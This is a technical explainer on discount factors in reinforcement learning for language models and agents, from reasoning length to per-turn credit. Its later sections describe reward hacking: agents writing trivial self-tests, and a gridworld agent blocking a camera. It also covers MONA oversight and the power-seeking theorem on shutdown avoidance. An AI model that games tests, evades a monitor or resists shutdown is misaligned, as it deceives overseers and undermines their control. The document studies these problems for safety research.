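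This explanation assumes that the researchers' version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. They don't say whether it does, but they used Hugging Face's TRL library, and the *TRL documentation* lists this division as the default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page warns that without it, the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the rewards, so the length differences in the sweep would have produced advantages of around 0.00005, far too small to shorten answers visibly. The results therefore suggest that the training included the division.

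If γ cancelled completely, though, all the discounts in the sweep would have had about the same effect, and Ayoub and colleagues found that lower values shortened answers more. A likely reason is a small constant that GRPO code adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In a different library, for example, ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module* has a default of 10⁻⁶. With a constant c, the advantage in an all-correct group becomes

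−(K_i − K̄) / ( σ_K + c/(1−γ) )

The constant has the same effect as adding c/(1−γ) tokens to the spread in length. The table shows how much of the full length preference remains when σ_K is 50 tokens.

| 1−γ | c = 10⁻⁶ | c = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 83% | 5% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 93% | 11% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96% | 20% |

With the larger constant, γ controls how strong the preference is. A value of γ that works well in one library may therefore have a quite different effect in another, even if the developer changes nothing else.

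GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards also explains the loss of accuracy at lower γ better than Ayoub and colleagues' account, in which strong discounting makes short answers preferable even when they are less accurate. At γ = 0.9999995 and a limit of 1,536 tokens, the discounted objective would give up at most 0.08 percentage points of accuracy to save tokens. GRPO can give up more because the division amplifies small differences in reward due to length when every answer in a group is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight are all correct, and these groups push it towards shorter answers. At a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups still do so. This pressure weakens as the model makes more errors, but it may not weaken soon enough to prevent a loss of accuracy.

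### Per-token and whole-answer discounting

The two studies discount differently. PPO discounts the reward separately for each token, according to the token's distance from the end of the answer. Ayoub and colleagues discount the score once and give the result to every token. The table shows the difference for correct answers with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.999, before any baseline is subtracted.

| Length of answer | Per-token: first token | Per-token: last token | Whole-answer: every token |
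|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |

Per-token discounting gives earlier tokens less credit for the outcome. A good plan at the start of a 2,000-token answer gets a seventh of the credit that the final token does, and in longer answers it gets almost none. Whole-answer discounting gives every token in an answer equal credit, and its only effect is to reward shorter correct answers more than longer ones. It also matches the exact gradient of the discounted objective, unlike the usual PPO update.

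Even when all tokens share one score, a low γ can still favour a shorter but much less accurate approach. With whole-answer discounting at γ = 0.999, an approach that succeeds 40% of the time in 1,000 tokens is worth 0.147, while one that succeeds 90% of the time in 2,000 tokens is worth 0.122.

The difference in the size of the discount is at least as important. Yeo and colleagues set 1−γ to 0.001 or 0.01, which is 2,000 to 100,000 times the values in the sweep on Qwen3. They also allowed much longer answers. Average answer lengths in the other study ranged from about 100 to 1,300 tokens, and all its models were ordinary instruction-following models, so its results don't show that a discount is harmless for answers of 10,000 tokens or more.

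The results are therefore compatible. A large per-token discount hurt a model trained on long reasoning, and a tiny whole-answer discount shortened the answers of models that already wrote fairly short ones. A cleaner comparison would test both kinds of discounting on the same model at the same values of γ. At γ = 0.9999999, per-token PPO should behave almost as it does at γ = 1, because the first token of a 10,000-token answer still gets 99.9% of the reward and PPO has no group comparison to magnify the difference. At γ = 0.999, whole-answer GRPO would probably lose accuracy on hard problems, but less than PPO if unequal credit among tokens caused much of PPO's loss.

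### Explicit length penalties

A developer can also control length by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. With a penalty of c per token, a correct answer of K tokens scores 1 − cK, which is almost the same as γ^K when c = 1 − γ is small. Ayoub and colleagues argue that their theorem therefore extends to methods that use such penalties, if developers implement them correctly.

It matters whether the length penalty also applies to wrong answers. Suppose a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens and the model solves it 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99999, the expected return of an attempt is 0.05 × 0.905 ≈ 0.045, which is better than giving up. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token on every answer, it is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the best policy is to stop immediately. This penalty discourages long wrong answers, which a discount on a reward of 1 or 0 does not, but it also discourages attempts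 at problems the model is unlikely to solve.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases this difference. The table compares how a very small discount and a very small penalty affect the three kinds of group.

| Answers in the group | Discounted score | Per-token penalty on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Shorter answers favoured at full strength | Shorter answers favoured at full strength |
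| Correct and wrong | Correctness decides almost everything | Correctness decides almost everything |
| All wrong | No update from the score | Shorter answers favoured at full strength |

On problems the model never solves, the penalty trains it to produce shorter failed attempts. That saves tokens but may also remove the exploration that would eventually produce a first correct answer. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this problem and makes the penalty nearly equivalent to the discount.

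Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to adapt how much computation they use to the difficulty of the task. They do this because models that write long chains of thought are expensive to run. Ayoub and colleagues classify this as a method that penalises length.

Ayoub and colleagues compared their discount only with γ = 1, so their results don't establish whether it works better than an explicit penalty. A fair test would apply the same selection rule to both methods on the same model, then compare accuracy at equal length.

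Yeo and colleagues used their length-dependent reward for a different purpose. When they trained two models with γ = 1 and a plain reward of 1 for correct answers, the answers grew longer until many hit the limit of the context window, and accuracy fell. The new reward made length and accuracy more stable. It favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, which encourages the model to keep thinking about a problem it can't yet solve. Discounting a reward of 1 or 0 can only favour short correct answers.

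With enough training, however, rewarding length led the model to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself and to try alternative approaches less often, so the researchers added the repetition penalty. When they also tested a reward that rose with length for correct answers, answer length grew explosively. Designing a length-dependent reward gives a developer more control than choosing γ, but also more ways to encourage unintended behaviour.

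### One model with several discount rates

A fixed discount or penalty trains the model to make one trade-off between accuracy and length, but users may want different trade-offs for different questions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025) proposes training one model at several discount rates. The prompt could, for example, state the rate, so that a user could ask for a quick answer or a thorough one.

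By the approximation for J, 1,000 extra tokens are worthwhile at γ = 0.99999 if they raise the success rate by at least 1% of its current value, for example from 80% to 80.8%. At γ = 0.9999, they have to raise it by about 10% of its current value, from 80% to 88%. Both discounts are much stronger than those in the Qwen3 sweep, and a model would have to learn to behave differently under each.

Standard GRPO would make that difficult. In a group of correct answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor 1−γ, so both rates give nearly the same advantages. The model would learn to be equally brief on easy questions whatever rate the prompt asked for, and the rates would affect training differently only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. Hugging Face also lets users divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would preserve the difference. If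 that standard deviation is 0.4, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets an advantage about 0.02 lower than a very short correct one at γ = 0.99999, and about 0.24 lower at γ = 0.9999.

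## Experiments that discount by turn in agent tasks

An agent built on a language model works in turns: it writes a message, often containing a tool call, and the environment replies. Discounting once per turn instead of once per token makes ordinary values of γ usable again. At γ = 0.95, a reward 20 turns away keeps 36% of its weight under per-turn discounting, while a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps practically none under per-token discounting. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an episode can run to 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens, as Feng, Xue and colleagues note in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). With per-turn discounting at the same γ, the first turn of a 50-turn episode would still receive 8% of the final reward.

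A turn is also a natural unit for discounting because each tool call takes time and often money. A developer may prefer an agent that finishes in 6 calls to one that takes 20. *SeeUPO* (2026) gives another reason to treat whole messages as actions: it models changes in the environment directly.

### Guessing a number in fewer turns

The most direct test of a per-turn γ is in GEM, where Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. They used REINFORCE with "return batch normalisation". The algorithm computes the return from every turn of every game in the batch, then subtracts the mean of all these returns and divides by their standard deviation:

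A_t = ( G_t − mean(G) ) / std(G)

Suppose a batch contains one game won in three turns and another won in six, each with a final reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, the opening guess has a return of 0.81 in the short game and 0.59 in the long one. After normalisation these become −0.09 and −1.70, and the winning guess gets +1.31 in both games. Training therefore discourages the opening of the long game much more than that of the short one. At γ = 1 all nine returns are equal, so training favours neither game.

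In the experiment, smaller values of γ led to games with fewer turns, approaching the number that binary search needs. Liu and colleagues give this optimum as log₂(50) ≈ 5.6. The exact average is lower, because a guess can hit the number before the search has narrowed it down to one candidate. Binary search finds one number on the first guess, two on the second, then 4, 8 and 16, and the remaining 19 on the sixth:

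(1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 8×4 + 16×5 + 19×6) / 50 = 243/50 = 4.86

An agent that averages 5.6 guesses is still 0.7 guesses above the optimum. The room for improvement is small, since a player who picks at random among the numbers still possible needs only 6.2 guesses on average. At γ = 0.9, binary search has an expected return of 0.67 and the random player 0.60. At γ = 0.999, the returns are 0.996 and 0.995, so an agent gains little by learning the better strategy.

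Two sample games are consistent with this. The agent trained with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21, 23 and then 22. The agent trained with γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and failed to find the number in ten turns. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an incentive to win early. That can't be the whole explanation if a game ends after ten turns, because a lost game forfeits the reward at any γ. The lower γ may also have made learning easier, for instance by concentrating credit on the last few guesses.

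As the paper points out, standard GRPO lacks this incentive because it treats the whole game as one action. Discounting each game's score before comparing scores within the group, as in the work on shorter reasoning, would create the incentive. But every turn in a game would still get the same advantage, so the model would not learn which guess wasted time.

### γ = 1 inside a message and below 1 between messages

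An agent's developer may want to discount turns without discounting the reasoning inside them. Verlog, a training framework for long agent tasks, does this with two sets of parameters. Wentse Chen and colleagues set out the method in the *Verlog blogpost*:

1. The model plays an episode, and each reward goes to the last token of the message that earned it.
2. The critic estimates V before every token the model wrote. The calculation skips the environment's tokens, which the model did not choose.
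3. Starting from the last token of the last message, the algorithm works backwards with the usual recursion, A_t = δ_t + γλ A_(t+1). Inside a message, it uses γ = 1 and λ = 1.
4. At the last token of an earlier message, where the next token belongs to the following turn, it uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.
5. PPO updates every token the model wrote, using these advantages.

Inside a message, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel. A token in message k therefore gets

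A = G_k − V(s), where G_k = r_k + γ [ (1−λ) V_(k+1) + λ G_(k+1) ]

Here s is the text before the token, r_k is the reward for message k, and V_(k+1) is the critic's estimate at the start of the next message. For the last message, G_k is r_k.

In an example episode of three messages, the reward is 1 at the end, and the critic predicts 0.6 at the start of the second message and 0.8 at the start of the third. Working backwards gives G₃ = 1, G₂ = 0.980 and G₁ = 0.951. A token in the first message where the critic predicts 0.5 gets an advantage of +0.45, regardless of the message's length.

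The stated purpose of discounting by turn is to get agents to solve tasks in fewer steps. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 9% to 94% on one BabyAI task, opening doors in a grid world. In Crafter, a survival game, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 5.80 to 10.44, but its episodes lengthened from 172 turns to 196. Crafter gives rewards along the way, so an agent that survives longer can collect more of them, and a discount of 1% per turn does not outweigh that.

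The workshop abstract for *Verlog* reports that it outperforms a variant without the two-level method. Since the method sets λ as well as γ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount. The results also depend heavily on the critic. In BabyAI, Verlog trains on 8-turn segments of episodes that can last up to 128 turns. When a segment ends before its episode does, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards from the remaining turns.

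### Critics that predict one value per turn

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a critic that makes one prediction per turn, just before the model replies. They argue that mixing two very different kinds of transition pushes a token-level critic towards an average value. Most transitions add one token to the text, but at the end of a message the environment adds a whole block. The drawback of their method is that every token in a message gets the same advantage, so a sound plan and a mistake in the tool call that follows it receive equal credit.

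In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one critic network with two outputs, a value per turn and a value per token. The turn values use γ = λ = 0.95 and the token values use γ = λ = 1. Each token's final advantage is the advantage of its turn plus α times the difference between the token's advantage and the average token advantage in its message.

Unlike Verlog, VETTA leaves its token values undiscounted even across messages. As a result, a token's own advantage is the total reward still to come minus V(s). That total is the same for every token in a message, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves

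correction = α ( V̄ − V(s) )

where V̄ is the critic's average estimate over the message. The observed reward has dropped out. The division of credit inside a message therefore rests entirely on the critic, and earlier experiments found that critics for language models often track progress within an answer poorly.

Even so, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, mixing the two kinds of advantage gave higher success rates than token-level PPO or Turn-PPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The full method with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. The paper's four research questions cover the method's overall performance, how to combine the two signals and how to build the critic, but not the choice of γ. The results therefore support separate credit for turns and tokens much more than they support a γ of 0.95.

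*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes turns from tokens, but it defines its objective as the expected final reward, with no discount factor.

### Discounted turns without a critic

Feng and colleagues' GiGPO extends GRPO by comparing actions the model took in the same state in different episodes. The model attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm finds states that recur, such as the same page of search results. It then compares the discounted returns that followed each action in that state, and adds this to GRPO's undiscounted comparison of whole episodes.

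Their WebShop example shows the effect of the discount. In one episode, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the results, opens the right one and succeeds. In another, it clicks to the next page and fails. The table compares γ = 0.95 with γ = 1, assuming that the successful agent buys the product immediately after opening it. Each advantage is the return minus the mean return.

| Action on the results page | Return at γ = 0.95 | Advantage | Return at γ = 1 | Advantage |
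|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Open the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.67 |

Without a discount, opening the wrong product gets the same advantage as the correct choice, because both came before a success. With a discount, the correct choice gets a higher advantage, although the advantage for opening the wrong product is still positive. Other episodes in which the agent opened the wrong product and never recovered would lower that advantage further.

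With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO achieved success rates of 86.1% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. Removing the comparison within states lowered success, most clearly on the harder tasks. Measuring how much the discount contributed would require a run that kept this comparison but set γ = 1. GiGPO also depends on states that recur exactly. They often do in ALFWorld, but where none recur, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

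Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is an agent that searches the web and averages 23 reasoning steps per task. Moonshot AI trained it mainly with REINFORCE and gave step i of a correct T-step episode the reward r × γ^(T−i), to encourage shorter exploration. Training raised accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. The company reports neither the value of γ nor a comparison with γ = 1, so the discount's contribution to this gain is unknown.

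It is sensible to discount only correct episodes, because discounting a penalty for wrong answers rewards delay. An experiment in GEM may show this effect. When Liu and colleagues changed the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1, the agent overused its search tool on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, but did not learn to use its Python tool more on maths problems. They attribute this to sensitivity to the reward scheme, but the discount may be the more specific cause, since their settings list γ = 0.9 for question answering and γ = 1 for maths. Qwen3-4B had 11% accuracy on HotpotQA before training and without search. At that accuracy, the expected reward is −0.78, and delaying the answer by one call raises it by about 0.08, whereas delay gains nothing on maths. The two tasks differ in other ways, so testing this explanation would require a run on HotpotQA with γ =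 1.

### A low discount when every turn has a score

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest γ among these systems, 0.4. It trains the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, and tries again, four times per episode. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation.

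Each turn's reward is the discounted sum of its own score and the scores of later turns. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct at half the standard speed, and the third is correct at 1.5 times the standard speed. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. With γ = 0.4, and ignoring the fourth turn, the failed first attempt gets a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8 = 0.61 because it led to better kernels. Baronio and colleagues first tried scoring each kernel alone, which gave a failed attempt no reward even if it led to a better one. They also tried giving every turn the best score in the episode, regardless of what that turn contributed.

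They then compared γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8, and the sum of later scores with their maximum. The sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns of refinement, while the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns. The comparison did not include γ = 1.

The low value may be partly due to the normalisation. GRPO here compares all 64 kernels written for a task, regardless of turn, and early turns have a larger sum of rewards simply because more turns follow them. If every kernel scored 1, the sums for the four turns would be 4, 3, 2 and 1 at γ = 1, but 1.62, 1.56, 1.4 and 1 at γ = 0.4. A low γ reduces this false advantage. A separate baseline for each turn would remove it and might make a higher γ work better.

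After training, the best of 16 attempts was correct on 82% of test tasks, up from 56%, and the mean speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times the standard. Training on single attempts also reached 82%, but only 0.85 times the standard speed. Several parts of the method differ between these runs, so the gain in speed supports training over several turns and only indirectly supports the discount.

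The table compares the stated values of γ for episodes of typical or maximum length.

| System | Episode | γ per turn | Effective horizon | Weight of a final reward at the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Guessing game, 6 turns | 0.9 | 10 turns | 0.59 |
| Kevin | 4 kernels | 0.4 | 1.7 turns | 0.06 |
| Verlog | Crafter, 190 turns | 0.99 | 100 turns | 0.15 |
| VETTA | ALFWorld, 50 turns | 0.95 | 20 turns | 0.08 |

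### What an extra turn has to achieve

Agents often need extra turns to run tests, compare sources or ask the user what they meant. As with extra tokens, an extra turn increases the expected discounted reward only if it multiplies the success rate by more than 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, one check has to raise success from 80% to at least 84.2%, and ten extra turns have to raise it from 50% to 83.5%. At γ = 0.99, one check needs to raise success only from 80% to 80.8%. A developer who cares only about success would want the agent to make many checks that γ = 0.95 discourages.

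Discounting also puts long tasks at a disadvantage if the algorithm compares them with short ones. At γ = 0.9, the first turn of a successful 50-turn task has a return of 0.006, almost the same as in a failed task. If the batch also contains many short successes, return batch normalisation would make the opening moves of both the long success and the failure less likely. A good critic avoids this because it predicts a low value at the start of a long task, and GiGPO avoids it by comparing only attempts at the same task.

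Some evidence suggests that extra turns are useful. In an early ablation, Moonshot AI found that an agent that managed its context better used 30% more iterations and performed better. The experiment did not vary γ, but it is a reason for caution about strong discounts in research tasks. This concern applies less to Kevin, which always writes the same number of kernels during training and so can't finish early to collect a larger reward.

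A discount per turn can also shift work without reducing it. Extra tokens within a message add no discount, so the agent may write longer messages or combine several tool calls in one. This is useful when the calls take more time or compute than the extra tokens, and wasteful otherwise.

The simplest alternative is a turn limit with γ = 1. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work with GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns for efficiency. In the guessing game, a limit of six would make careful search necessary, because binary search always wins within six guesses and random guessing sometimes doesn't. But the agent can still guarantee a win within six after any first guess from 19 to 32, so the limit would not teach it to minimise the average number of guesses. In open-ended tasks, a limit tight enough to save turns also makes the longest tasks impossible.

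A fixed penalty per call gives finer control than discounting. Li and colleagues use a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which every move carries a time penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra turn is worthwhile if it adds more than one percentage point to the success rate, however many turns came before. The developer can also set a larger penalty for a slow search than for a quick calculation, whereas γ treats all turns alike. As with length penalties on reasoning, a penalty that also applies to failed attempts can teach the agent to give up on hard tasks.

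Rewards at each turn address a different problem, since they identify which turns helped without pushing the agent to finish quickly. But they have to measure real progress. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded a model for kernels that merely compiled or ran, it produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. In the game Crafter, which supplies intermediate rewards, Wentse Chen and colleagues found that training mostly strengthened skills the model already had. The model learned to place a furnace in almost every episode but never to make an iron sword.

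## Experiments that reward only the next step

At γ = 0, an action gets credit only for the reward that immediately follows it. The agent therefore learns nothing from whether its plan eventually worked, which seriously limits it on long tasks. The main reason to accept this limit is safety, because the developer would not want some of the plans that raise the final score.

### How a later reward can reinforce a bad first step

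Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the reward's designer did not intend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that need only one step from multi-step hacks, which need at least two.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program, and its final score is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Weak tests earn no reward themselves and help only by making a high final score easier to get. Training reinforces weak tests at γ = 1, because the return for the test-writing step includes the final score, but not at γ = 0, where the return includes only that step's own reward.

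The usual remedy for a reward hack is to notice it and change the reward, but this fails if nobody recognises the behaviour as bad. Training on one step at a time doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because the step that sets up the hack gets no credit for the inflated score that comes later.

### Approval in place of the later reward

An agent trained only on immediate rewards also has no reason to do useful preparation. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, address this with "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. After each step, an overseer estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The agent then maximises a one-step reward:

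r_MONA(s,a) = r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. Approval replaces γV(s') in the earlier formula Q(s,a) = r + γV(s'). PPO's critic learns that term from later rewards, whereas MONA's overseer sets it by judgement.

Two theorems in the paper follow from this. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the one-step agent is optimal for the whole task. If it equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But optimal means optimal for the reward as written, and if that reward is faulty, the optimal policy may be a reward hack. The theorems show that MONA agents can be capable, but the agents' safety depends on an overseer whose estimates leave out the gains from hacking.

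For the same reason, approval should not depend on observed outcomes. If the overseer let the agent finish the task and then reported the final reward, this would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. It would be safer if the overseer finished the task instead and reported the score, but the agent could still learn to nudge the overseer into completing a hack. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer should often just predict how useful the action will be.

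### Writing tests and code

In the main coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a Python problem in one message and a solution in the next. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the fraction of these tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

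Both training methods used these rewards, and the rating of the tests served as the approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the code's reward.

To see how strong this incentive can be, suppose thorough tests require a correct 300-character solution, while trivial tests accept a 35-character function that returns a constant. Both sets of tests are correct and earn the full test-writing reward of 0.2, which includes a bonus for writing the requested number of tests.

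| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code reward | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Credit for writing the tests, γ = 1 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Credit for writing the tests, γ = 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Credit for writing the tests, γ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A discount factor of 0.95 per turn hardly changes the incentive because the reward for the hack comes only one turn later. Only a γ at or very near 0 removes the incentive.

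Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. In another example, an ordinary agent tested only the empty list and wrote code that always returned an empty list. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had written.

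The result is good evidence that passing reward back from the second step caused the hack, since nothing else differed, but weaker evidence that MONA teaches good testing. The approval score did not depend on coverage, so thorough tests earned no extra reward. It may even have slightly favoured easy tests, because a valid test with a wrong expected output scored only 0.3. MONA's tests probably remained useful because the starting model already wrote reasonable tests and training put little pressure on it to stop.

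The penalty on code length rewards trivial tests even when Gemini could solve the real problem, and the researchers think this strengthened the hacking. They also told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve with training.

### Blocking the camera

The gridworld experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

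Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval as the value function of a policy that solves the task as intended. They varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent optimised its reward. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but with longer horizons it did. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, though some horizons still gave good results without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

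A fixed horizon, unlike a discount, gives no direct weight to rewards beyond it. But a strong enough discount can also remove this hack. Suppose the intended solution scores after 5 steps and the hack scores after 10 and 15. Ignoring the step cost, the hack has the higher return when γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ > γ⁵, which is true when γ is above about 0.91. However, a developer who has not discovered the hack doesn't know how many steps it takes.

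The researchers repeated the comparison with PPO. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) extracted the final rates from their released data and added small experiments with a learned overseer.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

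The first two rows confirm the published contrast but do not replicate it, because Heath did not rerun the full training. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always hacked, and training with MONA made it behave as intended. MONA can therefore correct an agent that already hacks, as well as keep an agent from discovering the hack.

Heath's learned overseer consisted of two classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for hacking, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The agent did neither about 88% of the time, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also needed labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant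 for cases where the overseer can't recognise it.

### Costs and limits of MONA

MONA rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that looked like a blunder to top players. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on current systems, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those, and presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

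The method does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. A chatbot can still learn to flatter the user, and an agent can still learn to make a bad action look good to the overseer. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The developer also has to keep steps small enough to judge, but smaller steps require more judgements.

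Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may already tend to hack because of earlier training, or each step of a hack may happen to look useful. Nor does reward always change smoothly with the horizon. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### The power-seeking theorem

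A more general concern about long horizons is that staying in operation and keeping options open help with many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version of this for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as a normalised average of its optimal value over many reward functions.

Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state that it can never leave, or enter a corridor and then settle in any of three other states. Each state has a different reward per step. In this theory, γ = 1 means maximising the average reward per step over an endless run, so time spent in the corridor doesn't matter, and the best policy settles in whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, shutdown is best in a quarter of the arrangements. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the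 rewards of shutdown and the corridor, so shutdown is best in half of them.

The main theorem generalises this example. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and the remaining outcomes don't overlap with either, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. As a corollary, optimal policies tend to avoid a shutdown state when the agent could settle elsewhere.

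These results assume a finite number of states and actions, a fully observable environment, rewards that depend only on the state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Some of the paper's other theorems hold at every γ, but they require symmetries that are harder to satisfy. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal at those values of γ. The action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In one of their examples, it is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

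Language model training at γ = 1 maximises a total over a finite episode, not an average over an endless one. The theorem can apply to text if every finished answer is treated as a permanent state whose reward is its score. Stopping immediately leads to only one answer, while continuing leads to many, so continuing is optimal for most ways of scoring answers. Continuing keeps options open, but this has no obvious connection with resisting human control.

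### From optimal policies to trained networks

The most important objection is that the theorem describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. "Most reward functions" also refers to a count of rearrangements, and developers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random.

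Later work narrows this gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes extensions to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals. One of these, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), assumes that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and shows that many such goals favour avoiding shutdown in new situations. But it is uncertain whether language models have such goals.

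Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support a strong enough claim to justify the argument for existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, but finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, so a tendency to seek power is of little use in predicting what the agent will do. It is more useful when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. The theorems are therefore a reason to take long-horizon incentives seriously, but they are not evidence that changing γ from 0.99 to 1 makes a language model seek power.

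### The end of the episode

Even at γ = 1, the return includes only rewards from within the training episode. A model trained on single maths answers therefore gets no credit for effects on later conversations or training runs. A multi-step hack can be directly reinforced only if its setup and reward fall in the same episode.

Splitting an episode in two has the same effect as setting γ to 0 at the boundary, as long as the critic doesn't carry an estimate of later rewards across it. Farquhar and colleagues implement MONA by splitting each recorded episode into one-step episodes before the policy update. Lengthening an agent's episode from one message to a week of work could therefore change its incentives much more than a small change in γ would.

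The reward can still reflect concerns beyond the episode. If a rater scores financial advice on whether it will leave the user better off in 20 years, training favours far-sighted advice even though the episode lasts one message.

### Training γ and a model's own patience

The same example shows why the γ used in training is not the model's own time preference. The model normally never sees γ. It can learn to recommend saving for retirement when trained at γ = 0, if the overseer approves of that advice, or spending everything today when trained at γ = 1, if that earns more reward.

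The γ used in training can still affect how patiently a model works. In the experiments on long reasoning, a low γ reduced accuracy and made the model switch approaches more often. The model learned this behavior on a particular kind of task, and it need not carry over to choices about money or the model's own future.

Asking a model whether it would prefer $100 today or $120 next year does not reveal the discount factor γ used to train it. Its answer may come from human writing in the pretraining data or from the raters' preferences. To find out whether γ affects such choices, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different values of γ and compare their answers.
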